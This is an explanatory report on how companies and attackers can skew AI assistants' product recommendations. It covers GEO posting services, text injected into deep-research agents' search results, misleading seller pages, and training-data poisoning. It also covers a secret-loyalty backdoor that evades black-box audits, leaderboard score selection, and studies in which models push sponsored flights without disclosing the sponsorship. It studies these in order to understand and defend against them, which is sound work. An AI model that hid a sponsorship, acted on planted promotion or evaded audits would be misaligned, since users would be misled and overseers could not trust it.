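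Liu and colleagues also bought a GEO package for $14. The vendor put 13 posts about another invented topic on five platforms within 28 minutes, and one assistant cited a post within an hour. Such a service can therefore work, but a single purchase is not enough to tell how often. The invented topics also had little competing material for the assistants to draw on, and Liu and colleagues do not claim the method would reliably change an answer about real products.

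Popular subjects are harder to influence because many pages already discuss them. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, tested whether an attacker could overcome this by adding a few words to a page that AI systems already use. They put 176 questions on 11 topics, such as restaurants and antivirus software, to STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. These are open-source deep-research agents, which break a question into many searches and write a report with sources.

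User-generated content made up 17% to 23% of the pages the agents retrieved, and some pages appeared repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions in one group about comparing products. An attacker who chose such a page would not have to guess the exact wording of a question.

Zhang and colleagues did not post anything online. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting a fictional product or service to the extract from a popular user-generated page. The addition could work only if the search returned that page, an event they call $E$. The chance of a mention $M$ in the final report is therefore

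$$\Pr(M) = \Pr(E) \times \Pr(M \mid E).$$

| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search returned the altered text | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report mentioned the product, when it did | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report mentioned the product, over all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The range that Zhang and colleagues emphasize, 38% to 51%, covers only runs in which the search returned the altered text. Over all runs, it was 22% to 37%. When the agents read whole Reddit threads instead of short extracts, the range fell only to 18% to 31%, even though the added text was then at most 4% of what they read.

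The topic made a large difference. When STORM received the altered text, it always mentioned a fictional roadside-assistance service but never a fictional cryptocurrency. For questions about muscle-building and weight-loss supplements, the agents hardly ever retrieved the altered page, perhaps because health authorities' websites crowded out the forums.

After moderators reported real attempts to manipulate discussions of supplements, Zhang and colleagues examined the subject more closely. They gave Co-STORM 460 questions from Reddit, such as whether a compound was safe to take, about substances with little good evidence behind them. The agent received the altered text in 99 runs and mentioned a nonexistent compound in 46 of them, or 10% of all runs. This rate was lower than for most other topics, probably because the questions were more varied and no single page answered many of them. People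 could still be harmed if they act on the advice.

Zhang and colleagues could not run the full test on the commercial agents from OpenAI and Google, because those agents search from the companies' own servers, where outsiders cannot intercept the results. They considered it unethical to post false claims on real websites, so they compared the agents' citations instead. User-generated content made up 12.1% of the sources that Gemini Deep Research cited, but only three of the 748 pages that OpenAI's agent cited. OpenAI's agent may therefore be much harder to influence in this way, although an agent can also use a page without citing it. The open-source agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a newer model might be less likely to rely on claims about an unknown brand.

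### How far can promotion move a product?

Early experiments showed that hidden commands could influence commercial search assistants. In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2025) added instructions for the model to web pages advertising fictional cameras. With the instructions, Bing Copilot recommended such a camera 59.4% of the time, up from 34.0% and slightly above the 57.9% for real cameras from brands such as Nikon. The researchers told Bing to look at their website, so they did not test whether it would find the camera by itself. They disclosed the problem in March 2024, and Microsoft added protections, so today's assistants may respond differently. When several sellers used the trick at once, they faced the same prisoner's dilemma as the humidifier sellers.

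Later work has focused on rewriting product descriptions, which requires no commands to the model. *E-GEO* (Bagga, Farias and colleagues, 2025) took 2,000 shopping questions, each with ten Amazon listings, and tested whether rewriting one listing made five language models rank it higher. The easiest way for a seller to do this is to ask a chatbot to improve the description. On average, this moved the product between 0.36 places down and 0.57 places up, depending on the chatbot.

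Following common marketing advice often lowered a description's ranking. Descriptions written like advertisements fell 1.2 to 2.3 places. Bagga and colleagues then had software repeatedly revise the rewriting instructions, using the rankings as feedback. This usually helped, but no version gained as much as one place on average with any of the five models.

*GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 methods on 729 products and documents, using older and smaller models, and also found modest gains. The best of the ten ordinary rewriting styles moved an item up by about one place in a list of ten. Strings of text computed from the ranking model's weights moved it up by less than a third of a place. The most effective method tested many versions of a text on the ranking model and kept the ones that scored best. Any seller who can question an assistant repeatedly could do the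 same.

Results from different experiments are hard to compare. Nimase and colleagues found that changing only the evaluation script could alter a method's measured gain fivefold. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of 45 studies, notes that visibility also depends on the date and the user's location.

*SafeGEO* found much larger effects because it tested a different kind of rewriting. In each shopping case, the researchers chose products that were worse than the best option or failed one of the user's firm requirements, then rewrote a page that the seller controlled. For example, a user might need a chair that fits under a low desk, and the seller's page might omit the chair's height or falsely claim that it fits. For comparison, the researchers also tested a truthful version of the page in the same format.

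The model Gemma 4 put the inferior product in its top three 3.4% of the time with the truthful page and 79.6% of the time with realistic misleading pages. A product that broke a firm requirement came first in 75.6% of cases, up from 16.9%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the most resistant of the four models, still put the inferior product in its top three 72.6% of the time, up from 4.6%.

However, the good products mostly stayed in the list. Gemma's top three included one of the best options in 67.9% of cases with misleading pages, compared with 71.2% with truthful ones. A shopper who checks all three recommendations could still find a suitable chair, but one who buys the first would often get a chair that does not fit.

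A real seller would also need to get the page retrieved, but hiding or inventing relevant facts appears to be far more effective than writing in a style that models tend to rank highly. Bagga and colleagues required their ordinary rewrites to stay factual, and the gains were less than one place in the ranking. When sellers could mislead the model about the feature the user needed, a product that should have lost usually made the top three.

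### Do models reward honest descriptions?

Bagga and colleagues found some evidence that models penalize manipulation they notice, at least when they are told to look for it. The researchers instructed the ranking models to mark down misleading descriptions and list any questionable ones. They tested 14 manipulative styles, including invented reviews and extreme superlatives. Descriptions in the styles that the models flagged most often tended to fall furthest in the rankings.

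The researchers then used software to search for instructions that would rank well without being flagged. Three of the four starting instructions were manipulative, and all three drifted towards careful, factual prose. The models had flagged every description written with superlatives, but after the search they flagged fewer than 8%. With GPT-5 as the ranking model, the average result changed from a loss of 4.14 places to a gain of 0.52.

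Bagga and colleagues conclude that under this defence, companies succeed through better content rather than manipulation. But a flag shows only that the model noticed something suspicious, and the model can miss a false claim or an omission in neutral-sounding text. One of the most effective pages in *SafeGEO* was a comparison that left out an inferior product's main drawback and referred vaguely to evidence. With that page, Gemma put the product in its top three 84% of the time.

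### Which defences help?

A defence against hidden commands does little against misleading evidence. *SafeGEO* found that when models were told to ignore any instructions in their sources, inferior products reached the top three almost as often as before, and slightly more often with one model. Asking models to give reasons and cite sources raised that rate for two of the three models tested. Checking the evidence before ranking was the most effective defence, but it still left the rate between 39% and 73%.

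Filters that look for strange text don't work well. Some older attacks used strings of gibberish, so Zhang and colleagues tested three methods that measure how predictable a passage is to a language model. The promotional sentences in their tests were more fluent than real forum comments, so a filter for odd text would have removed the real comments and kept the promotional ones. Comparing finished reports did not help either, because a manipulated report was usually very similar to the honest one except for the added recommendation.

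A language model can judge whether a description seems intended to influence a ranking. Nimase and colleagues found that, on average, such a judge could distinguish text written with every effective method from ordinary text. But when they set it to flag only 6% of honest descriptions, several of the strongest rewrites still kept most of their gain. Honest sellers also want to rank well, so the judge has to distinguish between descriptions written for the same purpose.

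Blocking sites that host user-generated content would stop the attack that Zhang and colleagues tested, provided the blocklist included the affected site. When they removed eight of these sites from Co-STORM's searches, the average quality score of its reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. The researchers warn that these scores may not reflect the loss of useful content, such as first-hand accounts of using a product. Someone asking how to cancel an internet contract may get better advice from other customers than from the company's website.

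Another approach is to rank sources by reliability. An official of the China Advertising Association told Beijing Youth Daily that DeepSeek gives most weight to government websites, brands' registered sites and central media, and treats self-published accounts as high-risk. This should weaken networks like the one in *GEOHunter*. But an employee of a GEO firm told the same newspaper that the firm also pays for articles on news sites, because models give established media more weight. If those sites don't label the paid articles as advertising, the assistant will rank them among its more reliable sources.

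Tang and colleagues recommend looking at accounts as well as articles. A ranked list of chairs may look normal on its own, even if several accounts published lists with the same winner on the same day. An assistant reading one page cannot detect this pattern, but the platform that hosts the accounts can. Sometimes the same company runs both the assistant and the platform. Baidu, for example, runs the assistant Wenxin and also Baijiahao, one of the three platforms where the network published its articles.

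## Can commercial influence reach the trained model?

A preference in a model's weights is harder to remove than a planted web page or a planted instruction in an assistant's memory. The page stops affecting answers once the assistant can no longer find it, and a user can delete the instruction. A preference in the weights affects everyone who uses the model, and the developer may have to retrain the model to remove it. It can also shape answers that the assistant could have looked up. In *How Language Models Learn Taste*, Parikh (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to recommend a brand in 42 product categories with web search available, and the model never searched.

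A company could try to influence a model's weights through the web text developers collect for pre-training, or through the examples and ratings they buy for post-training. Both routes have worked in experiments, but there is almost no evidence that an ordinary company has used either to promote itself in a deployed model.

### Why a rare trigger is easy to teach

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document started with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens (pieces of words). The goal was to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared but write normally otherwise.

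The backdoor worked with 250 documents in models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents. An attacker therefore seems to need a roughly fixed number of documents, regardless of the dataset's size.

This does not mean that 250 flattering articles would make a model favour a particular chair. As a simplification, suppose that a model's response to a phrase depends on the attacker's share of the documents that contain it:

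$$s = \frac{n}{n+m},$$

where $n$ is the number of documents from the attacker and $m$ the number from everyone else. Nobody else uses an invented trigger, so $m$ is zero and $s$ is 100% in a dataset of any size. If 100,000 other documents mention a brand of chair, 250 articles give the attacker a share of about 0.25%, and a larger dataset would probably reduce it further. Real training is more complicated than counting documents, but the same reasoning suggests that an unknown brand would be easier to promote than a famous one.

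A general preference also has to work in many different conversations. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, compared a simple backdoor with a secret loyalty in the same 7-billion-parameter model. The backdoor, which made the model answer one fixed sentence with another, worked every time after fewer than 900 training examples. The loyalty made the model encourage extreme acts that would benefit a certain politician, but only when the user already held suitable extreme views. It took about 60,000 conversations to make this behaviour appear in roughly 70% of the cases where it should. Many of those conversations taught the model when *not* to show its loyalty, so a cruder preference might need fewer.

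Lamerton and Roger also tested whether ordinary data would dilute the loyalty. They kept the poisoned examples at about 48,000 and added enough normal conversations to reduce their share to 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125%. The loyalty appeared in 61.5%, 64.5% and 55.5% of the relevant test conversations, respectively, and these differences could be due to chance. Extra clean data therefore did little to protect the model, much as Souly and colleagues found. But Lamerton and Roger did not test smaller amounts of poison, and an outsider would struggle to get 48,000 examples into a developer's private data.

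An automated auditor brought out the loyalty in only 3 of 300 conversations with the diluted models, so it was hard to detect but might also seldom appear in real use. Checking the training data worked better. When another AI model rated 100 conversations from the most diluted dataset, it gave three the highest level of concern, and one of those was poisoned. But the poisoned examples encouraged political violence, and a monitor would have much less reason to flag praise for a chair.

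### From a blog comment to the weights

A chair maker could post comments about its chairs under thousands of blog posts. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often such comments would end up in training data. The researchers replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages from Common Crawl, without posting anything on real websites, and ran the pages through the tools that produced Dolma 3, a public training dataset.

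About 3.4% of the pages had comments. Of the planted comments, 71.9% survived when the software extracted the text from the page, and 5.5% of those got through the filters for language and quality. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

Although small, 0.13% of the pages is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3. To place 250 comments in the final dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages. Most have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments, which software could automate. Spam filters on the websites would raise this number, and commercial developers may filter their data differently.

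Buying ordinary online ads would not influence a trained model, because the text that web crawlers extract does not include the ads' content. Some developers have an AI model rewrite web text before training. This rewriting removed gibberish attacks but preserved about two-thirds of the claims meant to change a model's beliefs, so it would be a weak defence against promotion.

Graf and colleagues then tested whether planted text could teach a preference between companies. They wrote short exchanges saying that Citroën was better than Renault, Boeing better than Airbus, and Pfizer better than Moderna. They added these to the pre-training data of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters, and later fine-tuned the models on clean conversations. To measure the effect, they checked how often a model found a sentence praising the promoted company more probable than the same sentence with the names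 swapped. The largest model gave these results:

| Promotional share of pre-training tokens | Preference after pre-training | Preference after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| 0.001% | 63.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.01% | 71.2% | 54.6% |
| 0.1% | 71.5% | 54.0% |

Pre-training on the promotional text clearly changed the model, but fine-tuning removed most of the change. The remaining shift of two or three points is hard to distinguish from chance because each pair of companies had only 20 test sentences. The promotional text also consisted of exchanges labeled "User" and "Assistant", which a filter could easily find. Without the labels, the largest model showed no preference for the promoted company after fine-tuning.

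The amount of promotional text may matter more than its share of the data, as it does for triggers. By a rough calculation from Graf and colleagues' results, about 260,000 promotional tokens shifted their smallest model by 9.5 points before fine-tuning, and about 280,000 shifted a model 11 times larger by 11.1 points.

The lowest dose in the table is about 520,000 tokens, or about 10,000 comments of the length they used. If 4% of comments survive, a company would have to post about 250,000, and fine-tuning would undo most of the effect. Longer articles might be a more practical way to supply that much text. The Chinese network that Tang and colleagues mapped published 1,185 articles naming a single road bike maker, though it is unclear how many entered any model's training data.

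In the closest case involving a deployed model, text that a security researcher planted in code repositories weakened DeepSeek R1's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne treat this as proof that such attacks already happen. The case shows that public text can affect a commercial model, but the researcher's aim was to get around the model's restrictions, which is quite different from making it prefer a product.

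### Where models get their taste in brands

Post-training can change brand preferences even when nobody intends it to. Parikh asked 102 models about 42 product categories. Nike was the most common answer when the models were asked to name a running shoe brand, but Brooks was the most common choice when they were asked to recommend some and then pick one. The most common answers to these two kinds of question differed in 26 of the 42 categories.

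To find out where these preferences came from, Parikh studied three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The largest change came during direct preference optimization (DPO). In this stage, the model trains on pairs of answers to the same question, and the training makes it more likely to produce the answer that a judge preferred. Parikh gave the models a choice between the famous brand and the one that the 102 models usually picked. DPO raised the probability of the usual pick by 11 to 24 points, depending on the model. (When one of the models wrote its own answers, however, most of the change came in a later stage.)

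The training data contained almost no examples that could have taught these choices directly. Among 260,000 pairs of answers used for one model family, Parikh found only three in which the preferred answer recommended the usual pick in a relevant category. The model that rated the answers may partly explain the choices. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated the answers for another model, Tulu 3, and DPO moved Tulu 3's choices 8 points towards the brands that GPT-4o recommends. This evidence is only suggestive, because Parikh had to use a later version of GPT-4o than the one that rated the answers.

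These results make it harder for a company to predict what its promotion will achieve. It could spend heavily on getting praise into the pre-training data, and a later training stage could still make the model favour another brand. The results also make tampering harder to prove, since a model can acquire a strong preference without any company paying for it. In theory, a company that influenced a judge model could affect every model trained on its ratings. Parikh leaves open how a brand could create the associations that lead models to recommend it.

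### Paid raters and their shortcuts

People also write and grade post-training examples, often through vendors such as Mercor, which hires professionals by the hour and sells the resulting data to AI developers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site ifeng, describes a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions that a chatbot's users might ask. For each question, they also wrote an ideal answer and detailed criteria for a good one. Developers can use such criteria to grade work that has no objectively correct answer, such as advertising copy. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed it.

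Pay depends on expertise. The worker in the article first saw an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour or more, while recruiters offered attorneys up to $400, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The work can also be insecure. Mercor paused the project two days after the worker started, then cancelled it.

Payment by the task and tight deadlines both encourage shortcuts. If a task pays $30 and takes an hour, a worker who has a chatbot do it in ten minutes can earn $180 an hour. Hourly pay removes some of this incentive, but a worker with a tight deadline may still use a chatbot to keep up. Fortune (2023) reported that some of Google's contract raters had as little as three minutes to check an answer, including answers about medication doses.

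There is good evidence that workers take such shortcuts. Scale AI, another data vendor, ran a programme called "Bulba Experts" to help train Google's models. According to Futurism, internal documents obtained by the magazine Inc. show that contractors flooded the programme with spam between March 2023 and April 2024. The spam included gibberish, false information and text from GPT models, and Scale AI paid many of the people who submitted it. ArnoldIT's *AI Management* (2025) includes a statement from a Scale AI spokesperson, who disputed Inc.'s story and said that the company removed spam before sending data to customers.

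Companies also make mistakes when they try to catch cheats. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes spreadsheets in which Scale AI labelled some contractors as "cheating" and listed others it had banned by mistake.

The problem has continued at other companies. Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that several OpenAI contractors had lost their jobs for having AI do their work. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (2026) adds that a single project can involve more than 10,000 contractors. The guidelines tell reviewers not to use AI-detection software, because it is unreliable. Reviewers instead look for repetitive wording, overuse of dashes and suspiciously fast work.

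These failures occurred in the production of data for commercial models, but nobody has measured how much bad data got past the checks or how it affected the models. The workers were trying to save time and had no reason to promote a product, and gibberish does not favour any brand. Answers from a chatbot could be less neutral, because they may pass on the chatbot's preferences, as GPT-4o's ratings may have done for Tulu 3.

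### Could a company buy favourable ratings?

A chair maker could try to bribe the people who write and rate the examples. Souly and colleagues mention that attackers might infiltrate a developer's contractors, but say researchers have studied the practicality of this much less than attacks on web data. They also describe an experiment by Wan and colleagues (2023) in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to make an older model, T5, treat chosen words and phrases as negative. A company might want to do something quite close to this to a rival's name. In other experiments that Souly and colleagues review, researchers planted backdoors by corrupting the ratings.

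Poisoning a commercial developer's training data would be much harder than bribing a forum user. In the Mercor project, managers did not tell workers whose model they were training, and reviewers checked the results. If each task took three hours, one worker would need 300 hours to write 100 poisoned examples. Few tasks would give the worker a chance to mention chairs, and a reviewer might notice if the worker kept doing so.

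A data vendor would have a better opportunity because it sees the whole dataset and knows the customer, but it would also have far more to lose. Mercor, whose customers have included OpenAI and Anthropic, reached a valuation of $10 billion in 2025, so a chair maker could hardly pay it enough to justify the risk of being caught. A small vendor that sells a few specialized tasks might be easier to corrupt, but this is conjecture.

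Users can also influence a model if its developer trains it on their thumbs-up ratings. A chair company could pay people to ask an assistant about chairs and give a thumbs-up to answers that recommend its own. The developer might notice many new accounts favoring the same brand, and people may also check the conversations. Tech Times UK reports that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the responses, partly to keep ChatGPT from flattering users too much. The documented abuse of feedback comes from raters avoiding work, and paying for ratings to promote a brand remains hypothetical.

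### Choosing the best score

There is much firmer evidence that companies have taken advantage of the tests that rank AI models. Here the companies are the developers themselves, and the results can affect which version of a model they release. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, people enter a question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The leaderboard turns these votes into scores. If one model scores $d$ points more than another, its expected share of the votes between them (leaving out ties) is

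$$P = \frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}.$$

A lead of 20 points therefore means winning about 53% of the votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 243 models and 2 million comparisons. They found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions on the leaderboard in March 2025, shortly before releasing Llama 4. Google had 10 private versions there between January and March. A developer could test many versions, publish the one with the highest score and keep the rest secret. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with these companies.

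Choosing the highest score is misleading even if all the versions are equally good, because some will happen to get more favorable voters. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

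LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, rejected many of the criticisms in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so their scores did not really differ. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the higher score still benefits from the error. With margins of about 21 points either way, the top score among 27 equally good versions would be roughly 20 points too high on average.

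LMArena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would disappear as people voted on the released model. It also said that any developer could test several versions, under a policy it published in March 2024. The researchers' simulations are less convincing than their real test. Their paper puts the gain at about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another, and LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily.

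Developers can also use the leaderboard's questions and votes to train their models. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the data. When the researchers increased the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its gains on other tests were limited. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the result does not show how much a model would gain with human voters.

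Even a small advantage can change a model's rank. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on another leaderboard. In 391 of them, the gap was too small to show that the higher-ranked model was better, even before allowing for any private testing.

Willison, a software developer and blogger, complained that LMArena's first reply had ignored the problem of developers choosing their best private result. LMArena later promised to mark such scores as "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. The mark would apply only if the developer had tested more than 10 versions at the same time, so a developer that tested 10 could still publish its best score without the mark.

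## Do AI companies' own incentives corrupt their systems?

In 1998, when Google was still a prototype at Stanford University, its founders, Brin and Page, warned in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that the goals of an advertising business "do not always correspond to providing quality search to users". One of the prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. A search engine that sold ads to phone companies would have had trouble justifying that result to them. Brin and Page thought hidden bias was worse than open advertising. A search engine could move friendly companies up slightly and their competitors down, and users would find the change very hard to detect.

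Google began selling ads in 2000, which created a conflict between the interests of its users and those of its advertisers. An AI assistant that carries ads has the same conflict, and it often gives a single recommendation where a search engine gives a page of links.

### Can an authorized change damage integrity?

A developer can train its own model to favour an advertiser, and a shop can tell the assistant on its website to push its most expensive chairs. Both changes are authorized, so both systems are intact under the usual security definition of integrity, and a tamper-proof log of all changes would show no unauthorized ones. The systems are also intact under NIST's definition, because an assistant that pushes expensive chairs is meeting the shop's objectives.

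The shop's customers may disagree. If they take the recommendation for impartial advice, someone has altered it in a way they can't see and would object to. US advertising policy is closer to their view. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) quotes a 2015 FTC statement under which ads that can't be identified as ads are deceptive if they mislead consumers into thinking the message is independent or impartial. That test doesn't depend on who approved the ad. Banerjee and Aarne's phrase "secret or unauthorized modifications" could support either side. It covers a secret change that the owner authorized, but leaves open whether a change is secret when only the users are unaware of it.

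Whether a company's own incentives can corrupt its AI system depends on why we are asking. A security team can't do much about a sales instruction from its own employer, so it has good reason not to define one as an attack. But a customer who buys a bad chair on the system's advice ends up with the same chair whether a stranger or the shop's manager biased that advice. If integrity also covers secret alterations, as it does here, disclosure is a reasonable place to draw the line. A labelled ad beside an answer doesn't change the answer, but an undisclosed payment that changes it damages its integrity for the user, even if every manager in the company approved the payment.

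### Ads in assistants by late 2026

OpenAI built its advertising business in less than a year. It began testing ads on 9 February 2026 with US adults on ChatGPT's free or cheapest paid plan. At first it charged $60 per thousand views and required advertisers to commit $200,000, according to PPC Land. The $60 rate was about eight times what the marketers in the ANA's study paid for ordinary web ads. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 in late August to more than 100,000 in October.

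ChatGPT's ad revenue was running at $1 billion a year by the end of August. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week, so ads were bringing in less than a dollar a year per user. OpenAI therefore has plenty of room, and a strong incentive, to earn more from each conversation.

In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises "answer independence", meaning that ads do not influence what ChatGPT tells people. OpenAI labels each ad as sponsored and displays it apart from the answer. It matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their reactions to earlier ads. Advertisers learn only totals, such as the number of clicks. People on the more expensive plans see no ads, and free users can turn ads off if they accept fewer messages a day.

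EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI separates ads from answers. One system writes the reply. Another turns the conversation into search queries and numerical representations to find matching ads, and a language model also reads the conversation and selects candidate ads. If the advertising system fails, ChatGPT still answers. This design keeps the advertiser's text away from the model that writes the answer, which rules out the simplest kind of corruption.

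OpenAI has changed other limits as the business has grown. In February, it did not let ads appear near sensitive topics such as health. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that the company now accepted some ads for health and financial products, and that it had changed its ad rules four times since March. Both rules could coexist, because OpenAI can accept an ad for a health product without showing it beside a medical question. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which lets people click on an ad to start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the advertiser. Users choose to click, but several messages later they may find it harder to remember that the agent works for the seller.

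OpenAI can also earn money from purchases. When it introduced a checkout inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged merchants a fee for each completed sale. It said ChatGPT would not favor products that people could buy this way. But if several merchants sold the same product, their ranking would depend partly on whether they had enabled the checkout, along with price, quality and availability. OpenAI said this was for the user's convenience, but it meant that a merchant that declined to pay could be ranked lower.

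Google puts ads in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, but Fortune (2026) reported in January that the company had kept them out of its Gemini app. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* lists ads in Google's AI Mode, Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the ads they see on apps such as Facebook and Instagram. Meta can do this without changing the assistant's answers, but it makes conversations about shopping more valuable to the company.

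In February 2026, Anthropic promised that Claude would show no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. In May, Aesop Academy (2026), a site for people learning about AI, still described the company as deliberately staying out of consumer advertising. Refusing ads removes one conflict of interest, but Anthropic also sells its models to businesses that have their own products to promote.

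### Does separating ads from answers go far enough?

In an essay on Schneier on Security in January 2026, just before ChatGPT's ads began, Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders predicted that AI companies would profit by manipulating users on behalf of advertisers and investors. They argue mainly from the history of Google, where they think two decades of advertising have turned the search engine into a product that serves the company better than its users. An assistant could have more influence than a page of links, because it can respond to each of a person's doubts. They cite a review of 121 randomized trials in which AI models were as good as people at changing attitudes and behaviour.

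Someone planning a holiday might be unable to tell whether an assistant recommends a hotel chain on its merits or for a fee. OpenAI says it takes no such fees for ChatGPT's answers. In March 2026 it reported that ads had not affected its measures of users' trust and that users seldom dismissed the ads. These figures show that users tolerate the ads, but they would be a poor test for hidden bias, because users don't lose trust over a bias they haven't noticed.

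Schneier and Sanders present no case in which payment changed an assistant's answers. They mention that many ChatGPT users already believed they were seeing paid placements, but users would probably suspect this whether or not it was true. The better argument for their position is that separating the ad system from the model blocks only one way for advertising to influence answers. A company could keep every ad out of the model's context and still train the model, or choose between versions of it, on measures that rise with ad revenue. An assistant that ended more answers by offering to compare chairs would create more chances to show chair ads, without any advertiser's involvement. There is no evidence that OpenAI has done this, and it says that it optimizes answers for helpfulness. Outsiders can't check, because they don't see what OpenAI measures when it decides which version to release.

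### Models told about a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what 23 models from seven companies do if someone ignores the separation and mentions sponsors in the models' instructions. Each model acted as the booking assistant on a travel site that earned commission from certain airlines. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour those airlines but did not require it. The user then asked for help choosing between two flights, and the sponsored one cost about twice as much.

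Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In a second experiment, the user asked to book a particular flight with an airline that was not a sponsor. Most models usually brought up a sponsored alternative anyway, and on average they failed to disclose the sponsorship in 65% of these cases. The table shows results for five of the newer models, averaged over rich and poor users and different amounts of reasoning.

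| Model | Recommended the dearer, sponsored flight | Did not disclose the sponsorship when raising an alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

The models that favoured sponsors least were not the most open about them. Claude recommended the more expensive flight less often than the other models did and almost never praised the sponsored alternative more highly than the flight the user wanted, but it hardly ever mentioned that the site had a sponsor. The models' promotion was deceptive but not fraudulent. Wu and colleagues found no false statements about either flight from any model, but models, mostly the weaker ones, hid the price of the alternative in about a fifth of cases.

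In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open models and two from OpenAI. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 47% of the time on average, with individual models ranging from 17% to 81%. In this version the sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500 and the other $500 to $700. At the midpoints of those ranges, a customer who followed a sponsored recommendation would pay $750 extra, and a site with a 10% commission would earn $135 on the ticket.

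The exact rates are less certain than the general pattern because both teams used AI models to judge the replies, and Maier and colleagues showed that the rates varied widely by judge. On the same 1,000 replies from the open models, one judge counted 47% as recommending the sponsored flight and another counted 71%. The share of replies that hid the sponsorship was 5% with one judge and about a third with each of the other two.

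### Are the models serving the company?

A model that recommends the dearer flight could be trying to maximize the company's commission, or it could simply be treating sponsorship as a mild reason to choose a flight. Wu and colleagues separated these possibilities by varying the commission and the user's wealth. They modelled the chance of a sponsored recommendation as

$$P = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right),$$

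where $c_n$ and $c_s$ are the prices of the ordinary and sponsored flights, $w$ is the user's wealth and $r$ is the commission rate. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The coefficient $\alpha$ captures the model's general inclination towards the sponsor, $\beta$ its concern for what the extra cost means to this user, and $\gamma$ its concern for the commission.

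Most models responded to the user's wealth, and fewer responded consistently to the commission. The difference is clearest in Maier and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5. With a 10% commission, the model recommended the sponsored flight to 10% of users who had $500 and 88% of users who had $200,000. Raising the commission from 1% to 20% never changed the rate by more than 7 percentage points. GPT-3.5's recommendations therefore depended much more on what the user could afford than on what the company would earn.

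*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that the models were only following instructions, which is what people who worry about AI safety should want. The post also points out that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, and that a wealthy traveller may well prefer a more expensive airline. This second point is fair in general but has less force here, because Wu and colleagues assigned the sponsors at random, so quality could not explain why a model preferred the sponsored flight.

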